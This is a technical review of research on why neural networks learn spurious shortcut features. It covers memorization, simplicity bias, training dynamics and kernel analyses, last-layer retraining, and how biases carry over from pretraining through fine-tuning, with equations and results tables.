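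For CelebA, they varied the width of a small image network. For Waterbirds, they passed the pictures through a frozen pretrained network, projected its output onto random directions, and fitted a logistic regression to the result, varying the number of directions from 1 to 10,000.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error, training | Worst-group error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
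| CelebA | Networks that fit all the training data | 0% | Up to more than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 projections | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

As model size increased, average test error fell, but worst-group error rose in models trained with upweighting. Small models did well on the worst group only with upweighting. With empirical risk minimisation (ERM), models of every size did badly on that group.

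These results are puzzling because a large model could use the same patterns as the small one and memorize the examples those patterns get wrong. To find out why it doesn't, Sagawa and colleagues made an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples. Each example had 100 numbers that were noisy copies of the label (the core feature) and 100 that were noisy copies of a spurious attribute. With 90% of examples in the majority groups and the core numbers far noisier than the spurious ones, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%. When the spurious numbers carried no signal, larger models no longer did worse.

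Two properties of the data controlled the effect. One was the majority share: when it fell to 50%, large models beat all the small ones on the worst group. The other was how cleanly the spurious feature signals its value, compared with the core feature:

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spurious}}}$$

Here *σ*² is the variance of the noise. Small models did better on the worst group only when *r* was at least 1. Increasing model size hurt performance on that group only when both the majority share and *r* were high enough.

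### Counting the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models learn the rule that requires the least memorization. For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with a label, a spurious feature and a core feature that can be either +1 or −1. The spurious feature matches the label on 950 examples, and the core feature matches it on 84% of the examples in every group. A model that uses only the spurious feature has to memorize 50 exceptions, while one that uses only the core feature has to memorize 160.

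They analyse a linear model whose input also contains many random noise values. With enough of these values, the noise vectors of different training examples are nearly orthogonal, so the model can memorize an example, meaning that it can correct its score on that example with almost no effect on its other scores. On such data, logistic regression converges, up to scale, to the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

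In the example, let each private direction have length 1, and let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the score that the two shared weights give to example *i*, counted as positive if it favours the right label. The private weight has to supply the remaining 1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*, so training in effect minimizes

$$w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spurious}}^2 + \sum_{i} (1 - s_i)^2$$

Using the spurious feature alone, with a weight of 1, gives a sum of squared weights and corrections of 1 + 50 × 2² = 201, because each of the 50 exceptions scores −1 and needs a correction of 2. Using the core feature alone gives 1 + 160 × 2² = 641. The smallest possible sum is 164, which comes from combining the two features, with a core weight of 0.21 and a spurious weight of 0.77. A new example has no private correction, so the feature with the larger weight determines the prediction. The model therefore gets every new majority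 example right and every new minority example wrong.

Giving each minority example 19 times the weight would make the groups count equally, but it doesn't help when the model can use the noise values to memorize examples. That model's solution is the widest-margin boundary described earlier, which reweighting doesn't move. Upweighting does work on a small model without the noise values, because it can't memorize the examples. The spurious feature then agrees with the label on only half of the total weight, so it doesn't help predict the label, and the model uses the core feature.

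Subsampling discards 900 majority examples, leaving 50 majority and 50 minority examples. The spurious rule still has 50 exceptions, but the core rule now has 16. Their totals become 201 and 65, so the core rule now has the lower total.

| Training | Core weight | Spurious weight | New majority examples right | New minority examples right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, upweighted | Positive | 0 | 84% | 84% |
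| Large model, all data, upweighted or not | 0.21 | 0.77 | 100% | 0% |
| Large model, subsampled | 0.67 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

The paper's theorem covers a more extreme case, in which at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority and the spurious feature has very little noise. The large model's worst-group error is then at least two thirds, while an upweighted model without noise values can stay below a quarter.

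Subsampling worked on real images, as the argument predicts. A large CelebA network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best network trained with upweighting. Their average errors were almost the same. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because nobody measured what the CelebA networks memorized. The argument also assumes that the core feature is noisy and that both features are equally easy to learn.

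### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) dropped both of those assumptions in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their data, every feature predicts the label perfectly, but some are simpler than others. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight-line pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is low for one class and high for the other, and several if the classes alternate in bands.

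Networks trained on such data used only the simplest feature, even though the others were just as predictive. Shah and colleagues found the same with images made by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class always paired a zero with a car, and images in the other always paired a one with a truck. Shuffling the photographs among the test images hardly changed accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to about chance.

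These data contain no exceptions, so the difficulty of memorizing exceptions cannot explain the result. The experiment shows that a network can ignore a fully predictive feature because a simpler one is available. But digits are much easier to classify than photographs, and it is not obvious how to compare, say, a bird with the water behind it by counting straight-line pieces.

### Geometric and statistical skews

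In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) also assumed a core feature that classifies every example correctly. They asked why even a linear classifier would then give any weight to a spurious feature that is sometimes wrong, and found two reasons.

They call the first geometric skew. Images of the same class vary, so fitting more of them with the core feature takes larger weights. If the spurious feature does most of the fitting for the majority examples, the core weights mainly have to fit the minority, and the weights can be smaller in total than if the model used the core feature alone. This resembles the memorization argument, but it applies even when the core feature is correct on every example.

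The second, statistical skew, can occur even when the solution with the smallest weights ignores the spurious feature. It arises because training stops after a finite time. A simplified version shows how. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature equals it in a share *p* of the examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. With an exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss on well-classified examples, the average loss is

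$$L = p\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spurious}})} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spurious}})}$$

Let *u* be the score on majority examples, *w*<sub>core</sub> + *w*<sub>spurious</sub>, and *v* the score on minority examples, *w*<sub>core</sub> − *w*<sub>spurious</sub>. Gradient descent with very small steps changes them at the rates

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-u}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-v}$$

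Starting from zero weights, the solutions are *u* = ln(1 + 2*pt*) and *v* = ln(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*). The spurious weight is half the difference between them:

$$w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + 2pt}{1 + 2(1-p)t} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It rises to a fixed level and stays there, while the core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically. With *p* = 0.95:

| Training time *t* | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious / core |
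|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The classifier gets every training example right throughout training. But if the core feature is weaker in a new picture, perhaps because the animal is half hidden, a conflicting background can cause a misclassification. At *t* = 100, this happens when the core feature falls below 37% of its strength in training. Increasing *t* from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only halves the ratio. If *p* is one half, the spurious weight stays at zero.

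### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that most studies had mixed together. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it indicates the right label. Its availability covers the factors, such as its size in the input, that make a network more likely to use it than its predictivity justifies.

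To vary the two separately, they drew a core value *z<sub>c</sub>* and a shortcut value *z<sub>s</sub>* for each example and combined them into an input of 100 numbers:

$$x = \alpha_c z_c w_c + \alpha_s z_s w_s$$

The vectors *w<sub>c</sub>* and *w<sub>s</sub>* have length 1 and random directions. Raising *α<sub>s</sub>* makes the shortcut more prominent without adding any information about the label. The core value alone predicted the label with 90% accuracy throughout, and the shortcut value was never more predictive.

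Some use of the shortcut is reasonable in this set-up. If the shortcut predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, the best possible classifier gives it about 40% as much weight as the core value, and gets 90.7% of examples right instead of the 90% it would get from the core value alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it, which gives a value between −1 and 1.

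When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the more available feature. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation produced it.

The same trade-off appeared in images. Each contained a circle, whose colour carried the shortcut value, and a square, whose colour carried the core value. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even if its colour was the less reliable clue. This may explain why networks use backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than the object does, although a real background such as a forest differs from a coloured circle in many ways besides size.

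Hermann and colleagues also prove that the bias is absent in linear networks and present in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks and examples that vary little within each class, and it approximates the ReLU case with a polynomial. It supports the experiments, but its assumptions are too narrow to justify the paper's claim that shortcut bias is "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures".

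### When spurious reliance lowers the test loss

Bombari and Mondelli study how reliance on a spurious feature affects the in-distribution loss. In their setup, the label depends only on the core feature and random noise, and the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature. To measure reliance, they replace the core feature with one from an unrelated example and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any covariance must then come from the spurious feature.

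Ordinary linear regression with more examples than inputs has no such reliance on average. It appears when a penalty *λ*‖*θ*‖² keeps the weights small. For example, suppose the core and spurious features are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. With plenty of data and no penalty, the weights are 1 and 0. With *λ* = 0.1, they are

$$\theta_{\text{core}} = \frac{1.1 - 0.81}{1.1^2 - 0.81} = 0.725, \qquad \theta_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1.1^2 - 0.81} = 0.225$$

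A squared penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one, so it spreads the weight over correlated features. With limited and noisy data, some penalty improves predictions on new examples. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty. Someone who tunes the penalty on an ordinary validation set will therefore choose a model that uses the spurious feature.

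This result assumes Gaussian inputs, a linear relationship, enough examples relative to the number of inputs, and core inputs that are uncorrelated with one another. In experiments with artificial Gaussian data and with photographs of boats and trucks, when spurious features were easier to learn, models also relied on them more and had a lower test loss.

A further theorem links this to model size. The researchers studied a model that passes the input through a very large number of fixed random units and trains only the output weights. Even with no penalty, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a positive penalty:

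$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{p}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\mu_1^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples, 2*d* the number of inputs and *p* the number of random units. The ratio *μ̃*²/*μ*₁² measures how far the units depart from a straight line. In one simulation with 2,000 examples, tanh, a common curved activation, acted like a penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious feature. A nearly straight activation acted like a penalty of 0.005, and the model hardly relied on that feature at all.

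### Shortcuts as kernel eigenfunctions

How fast a network learns a feature can also be calculated from its neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of outputs that training adjusts independently. In a very wide network trained with squared loss, the remaining error along pattern *i* shrinks as exp(−*ηλ<sub>i</sub>t*), where *η* is the learning rate, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern's eigenvalue and *t* is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

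Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this to a linear network and data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In the simplest case, the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, and the variance within every cluster is *σ*². A cluster with a share *π* of the data then has the following eigenvalue and final weight:

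$$\lambda = \sigma^2 + \pi, \qquad w = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

Suppose two majority clusters each hold 47.5% of the data and two minority clusters each hold 2.5%.

| Variance within clusters | Eigenvalue, majority | Eigenvalue, minority | Final weight, majority | Final weight, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.125 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.476 | 0.026 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The network learns the majority patterns faster whether or not examples vary within their clusters, but after training the majority has much more influence only if they do vary, as real photographs do. Assuming that the patterns are at right angles to each other makes the algebra easier but is unrealistic, since photographs of waterbirds on water and landbirds on water share a background.

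Lim and colleagues use this model to argue that the push towards wide margins, the mechanism in the memorization argument, is not the main cause of shortcuts. Squared loss does not keep pushing scores higher, yet the final weights above still depend on cluster size. They also consider a remedy that penalizes large outputs, and prove that with a very strong penalty, a linear network trained with the usual classification loss gives its features the same relative weights as under squared loss. Controlling the margin therefore doesn't remove the imbalance.

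Their evidence from real images is weaker. They trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and compared the true labels with "shortcut" labels, which gave each group the class the network predicted for most of that group's test images. Labels chosen this way must match the predictions at least as well as the true labels do, and the difference was tiny, about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds. The shortcut labels also aligned better with the top eigenfunctions, which is more informative, but the gap was again small. In one Waterbirds comparison it was 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045.

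They found a clearer contrast when they varied the network's initial weights. The networks learned to tell dogs from cats on a training set where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the shortcut label aligned better with the top eigenfunctions, and the network's predictions followed it. In a copy pretrained on ImageNet, the true label aligned better throughout, and the predictions depended more on the animal. The data were the same, so a feature's availability depends on what a network already represents as well as on the input. But ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so this comparison doesn't show what pretraining on unrelated pictures would do.

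Lim and colleagues also report a case where their measure fails. On a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, the predictions of a network trained from scratch ended up closer to the background labels than to the true labels, even though the background labels had lower alignment. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, the most common label, and the measure mostly reflected that earlier shortcut.

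### Gradient descent in the XOR model

Kernel theory usually treats the kernel as fixed, so it leaves out how a network's features change during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows those changes in a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one small batch of examples at a time.

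Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third value is the spurious feature, which matches the label except in a small share *λ* of examples. The remaining values are random. A network that learned the core rule, XOR, would classify every example correctly without using the spurious feature.

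The core rule is harder to find because neither of its two inputs is informative alone. When the first value is +1, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, depending on the second. The third value is informative at once, since its average product with the label is 1 − 2*λ*, or 0.9 if *λ* is 5%. Training then goes through three stages:

1. Within a very short time, the spurious part of each unit lines up with the unit's output, so that it pushes predictions the right way for the majority.
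2. The spurious part grows exponentially. The core part can grow at a similar rate, but the push that gets it started is smaller by a factor of about √*d*.
3. The network now classifies the majority with confidence, so those examples produce only tiny updates. This slows the spurious part, but it holds back the core part far more.

The main theorem is that, as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This holds at a point in training when a network would have learned the XOR rule if the spurious feature were absent. The proof requires small starting weights, large batches and a minority share that shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, so it does not cover a dataset whose minority share stays at 5%.

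For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on simulations and a simplified calculation. In the simulations, with 100 inputs and ten units, the network eventually learned XOR when the minority was large enough. It also retained the spurious feature, with some units carrying that feature and others carrying XOR.

The calculation follows a single unit and ignores the core part's effect on the loss until late in training. The spurious part settles at √*γ*, where *γ* = ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), and the core part, starting from size *c*, catches up at time

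$$\tau = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma}/c)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma}$$

With *c* = 0.01, this takes about 18 units of time if the minority share is 5%, 59 at 1% and 404 at 0.1%. A network trained for a fixed period may therefore learn the core rule on one dataset and miss it on another that differs only in the number of exceptions.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The explanations disagree most sharply about memorization. In the XOR model, every batch consists of fresh examples, so the network cannot memorize any of them, yet it still favours the spurious feature. Memorization therefore isn't necessary for shortcut learning. It remains a good explanation of why upweighting fails in large models trained to convergence, which the XOR analysis doesn't address.

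The results on linear models also seem to conflict. Hermann and colleagues find little bias in them, while Nagarajan and colleagues and Lim and colleagues find that they give weight to spurious features. Much of this disagreement comes from what each study counts as bias. The final weights that Lim and colleagues derive are optimal for a linear model under squared loss, so a measure that subtracts the best classifier's reliance on spurious features would not count them as bias. Statistical skew, by contrast, comes from stopping training early and would disappear if training went on forever.

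In these accounts, the effect of regularization depends on the training objective. In the regression analysis, which minimizes average loss, a moderate penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. In the group DRO experiments, a strong penalty likewise worsened worst-group performance for ERM, which also minimizes average loss, but greatly improved it for group DRO.

Longer training also has different effects in different settings. It slowly reduces statistical skew, and in the XOR simulations it lets the model learn the core rule if the minority is large enough. But in the memorization model, it leads to a solution that relies on the spurious feature.

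The accounts agree much more about the effect of balancing the data. With equal numbers of majority and minority examples, the memorization argument implies that training favours the core feature, statistical skew vanishes, and the majority clusters lose their eigenvalue advantage. LaBonte and Muthukumar likewise predict that discarding majority examples slows the early growth of the spurious feature. These predictions fit the good results of subsampling in practice. But balancing can't help when there are no minority examples. In the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, the digit always matches the photograph, so someone would have to collect or make pictures in which the two disagree.

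## What pretrained features change in supervised fine-tuning, 2020–2026

Most of the theory in the previous section describes models that start from random or zero weights, but most of the networks in the classic studies were pretrained. Beery, Zech and Sagawa and their colleagues all fine-tuned image networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the BERT model that failed on HANS had been pretrained on a large amount of text. Pretraining therefore does not prevent shortcuts. It can help by supplying core features or making them easier to learn from a few examples. It can also do harm, because a model may carry over a reliance on something absent from the new task's data.

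### Learning from a few counterexamples

BERT almost always answered "entailment" on HANS, where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT would have done worse without pretraining. They trained BERT on MultiNLI from random weights and compared it with pretrained BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

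Their second task was deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In the Quora training data, two questions made of the same words nearly always do. In the PAWS test set they often don't, because words have swapped places, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
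| BERT, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT, base size | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped a lot on HANS and hardly at all on PAWS. Guessing gives 50% on HANS, which makes even the best score there less impressive. If the large RoBERTa model got nearly all of the entailment examples right, as BERT had in the original study, it got only a little over half of the non-entailment examples right.

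Tu and colleagues looked in the training data for the source of the gain on HANS. MultiNLI contains 727 examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, presumably with a narrower definition.) Tu and colleagues deleted the non-entailment examples whose two sentences overlapped most. After a cut of 6.4%, most of the pretrained models did no better on HANS than guessing. Deleting that many at random did not have this effect. The cut removed many thousands of sentence pairs, so examples with only partial overlap probably helped the models too.

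So the pretrained models still needed counterexamples in the task's data to handle word order correctly, but fewer than a model trained from scratch. The number needed depends on the pattern. The Quora data contain only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, and these are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on 11,990 examples from each test set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are more than twice as long.

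Counterexamples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when the ordinary validation score levelled off would have lost much of the benefit.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. To measure how well it had learned to recognize birds, they tested it on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual images and 93.7% on grey. They repeated this with a training set with no minority examples, so the background always matched the bird. This network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual images and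 94.0% on grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

A network that always had the background to go by could still tell the birds apart. What it did badly was combine the two kinds of evidence. In an image classifier like ResNet-50, that happens in the last layer. All the earlier layers together turn a picture *x* into a list of features *e*(*x*), and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, leaves *e* alone and replaces the weights:

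1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced data.
2. Throw away the last layer.
3. Take a small set of examples with known groups, keep all of the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Compute *e*(*x*) for these *m* examples and fit a new linear classifier to the results.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

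The new classifier minimizes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(w; (e(x_i), y_i)) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which is useful when the balanced set is small compared with the number of features. Its strength *λ* is the only setting to tune.

The memorization example in the previous section shows why this can work. The large model there had both features but put more weight on the spurious one. Refitting the two weights on balanced data, where the spurious feature doesn't predict the label, would fix the problem without any new features.

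Kirichenko and colleagues used the benchmarks' validation sets as the source of balanced data. The group DRO column repeats published scores.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, last layer retrained | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
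| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matches group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, though it trains on validation labels that group DRO uses only for tuning. The ERM scores are also low because nobody tuned the models for the worst group. Compared with the well-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues, last-layer retraining gains about 7 to 9 points on the two datasets, rather than 18 on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA.

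Kirichenko and colleagues also applied the method to small networks trained on images similar to the stacked ones of Shah and colleagues, where networks used only the digit and ignored the picture below it. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a linear classifier fitted to the network's features on balanced data could identify the lower picture well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. This failed in the hardest case, when the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck, but it worked there too if the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images. A network can therefore sometimes, but not always, represent a core feature that has no visible effect on its answers.

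Retraining the last layer is less effective against texture bias. Retraining it on Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 34.0% and lowered its accuracy on normal photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on Stylized-ImageNet gives a shape bias of 81.4%. Another measurement weakens the case for shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues made in 2018. Their best network overall, trained on both stylized and normal images and then on ImageNet again, has a shape bias of 20.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's, so a stronger preference for shape in its final answers doesn't explain why it performed better.

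### Features that never trained on the task

The Waterbirds result does not show whether the network learned its bird features during fine-tuning or earlier, from the many bird pictures in ImageNet. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, checked this by skipping the fine-tuning. They froze a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to balanced Waterbirds validation images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%.

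Ordinary fine-tuning on the 4,795 Waterbirds training images gave 68.8% in the same tests, so training only the last layer of a pretrained network on Waterbirds worked better than fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning followed by last-layer retraining gives 91 to 93%, so fine-tuning the features first added only a few points. With a larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, last-layer retraining gave 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

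On Waterbirds, the failure comes almost entirely from how the last layer weights the features. Izmailov and colleagues found that group DRO also helps mostly by improving those weights. Before last-layer retraining, group DRO scored 90.6% and ERM 68.8%. Afterwards, group DRO scored 90.0% and ERM 91.1%. Across their six datasets, none of the special training methods beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points once every model had a retrained last layer. Retraining did not generally improve the best group DRO models, whose last layers were already about right, except on a satellite image dataset where the validation images also come from later years than the training images.

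Strong penalties on the weights also mostly change the last layer. Sagawa and colleagues had needed them to make group DRO succeed, but Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without any penalty had features about as good.

The Waterbirds conclusion does not carry over to every dataset. Training on the task improved the features more clearly on CelebA, MultiNLI, the satellite images and chest X-rays. On CelebA the best frozen network reached 88.3% and the best fine-tuned one 92.2%. For collapsed lungs on X-rays, where chest drains are the spurious feature, retraining the last layer often brought no improvement, so reweighting the same features did not solve the problem. Pretraining also mattered a great deal. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images, even with a retrained last layer. Izmailov and colleagues conclude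 that nobody should use Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns better features, though many papers do.

### Reliance that survives fine-tuning

The same persistence that preserves useful features can preserve harmful ones. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a linear model, where one can see exactly what fine-tuning leaves alone. Let *w*₀ be the weights of the source model, meaning the model after pretraining. Fine-tune it by gradient descent on *n* new examples (*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*), with labels of 0 or 1. The gradient of the logistic loss on one example is

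$$\nabla_w \ell = \left(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\right) x_i$$

where *σ* turns a score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, so every step moves the weights along one of the inputs or a combination of them. After any number of steps,

$$w = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i$$

for some numbers *c<sub>i</sub>*. Now take a direction *u* that is orthogonal to every fine-tuning input, so that *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*x<sub>i</sub>* = 0 for all of them. Multiplying both sides by *u* gives

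$$u^\top w = u^\top w_0$$

Fine-tuning does not change the model's reliance on *u*. A direction like *u* always exists when there are fewer fine-tuning examples than numbers in the input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and many fine-tuning sets have fewer pictures than that.

For example, suppose each input has three numbers, measuring the animal, the background and a yellow square, and the source model gives them weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 2. No fine-tuning image has a yellow square, so the third number is always 0 and its weight stays at 2, however much fine-tuning changes the other two. If a new picture has a score of −1.5, adding a square of strength 1 raises the score to 0.5 and reverses the answer. Testing on ordinary images would never detect this, because they have no squares either.

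Weight decay, a common form of regularization that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, slowly reduces a model's reliance on a spurious feature. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.001%, about 90% of that reliance remains after 10,000 steps.

Deep networks differ from this picture in two ways. First, if all layers can change, a training step on one image also alters how the network responds to patterns that the image doesn't contain. Second, when Salman and colleagues froze the features, they replaced the last layer with a new random one. Any surviving reliance therefore had to come through the frozen features, for instance because the yellow square activated the same features as a dog. The derivation gives a reason to look for inherited reliance in deep networks but doesn't prove that it occurs.

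They ran experiments in four settings, mostly with a ResNet-18. In the most artificial one, they added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, pretrained a network on the result, and transferred it to other tasks whose training pictures had no squares. They then measured how often adding a square turned a right answer into a wrong one, and compared that rate with the rate for a network pretrained on clean images.

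Another experiment used a more natural feature, the presence of people in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In the source data, dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. The fine-tuning set had 485 cats and 485 dogs, all without people. In the CelebA experiment, the source task was to tell old faces from young ones. Men made up 80% of the old faces, and women made up 80% of the young ones. The fine-tuning sets had equal numbers of old and young people within each gender.

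The researchers had planted or strengthened all these links. The last experiment used an ordinary ImageNet network, which tends to classify images with chain-like patterns as chain-link fences and images with yellow circles as tennis balls. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that include neither fences nor tennis balls, and then laid these patterns over the test images.

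| Link in the source data | Fine-tuning data | Frozen features | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square and dogs | No squares | Persists | Persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square and dogs | Squares spread evenly over classes | Partly persists | Disappears |
| People and dogs | No people | Persists | Persists |
| Men and old age | Only women | Persists | Persists |
| Men and old age | Equal numbers of men and women | Persists | Persists |
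| Fence or tennis-ball patterns | CIFAR-10 | Persists | Persists |

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the patterns pushed the fine-tuned networks towards predicting particular classes, but barely affected a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. This is good evidence that the sensitivity came from ImageNet. The experiment gives little indication of how often this sensitivity causes mistakes, because ordinary photographs seldom have patterns such as a fence drawn over them.

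The evidence is firmer for frozen features than for full fine-tuning. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square experiment on CIFAR-10 with other network designs, the effect carried over reliably with frozen features. With all layers trained, it was weaker in every other design than in the ResNet-18 from their main experiments. They also found that putting squares on more of the dog pictures made the source network more sensitive to them but did not consistently change sensitivity after fine-tuning, so a pattern that is rare in the source data may still affect the fine-tuned model.

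### Correcting an inherited bias

If a model keeps a reliance because the fine-tuning data contain no information about it, the obvious remedy is to add data that do. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested how well this works when all layers are trained. To make a heavily biased source model, they pretrained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, and for comparison they pretrained others to detect hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 other traits, and measured the difference in false positive rates between women and men, which shows how much more often the model wrongly detects the trait in one gender than in the other.

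The gender-trained model was more biased than the others on four traits: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Training on gender made no difference on the other seven. A bias was more likely to carry over when the trait was strongly linked to gender in the fine-tuning data and harder to see than gender. It also faded with more data, and the source model stopped making a difference at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

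The researchers then changed the mix of the fine-tuning images. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in those images, and the network had been pretrained on ImageNet without labels, using a method called MoCo.

| Women among people with eye bags, fine-tuning data | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
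| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Collecting the extra images costs money, but giving more weight to existing ones achieved part of the effect. At 40%, the reweighting reduced the gap to −0.17, with an AUC of 0.86. For chairs in COCO, a similar change shrank the gap from −0.024 to −0.002 in a network pretrained on pictures of places, while its AUC stayed at 0.84. With only 128 fine-tuning images, the mix had to change more.

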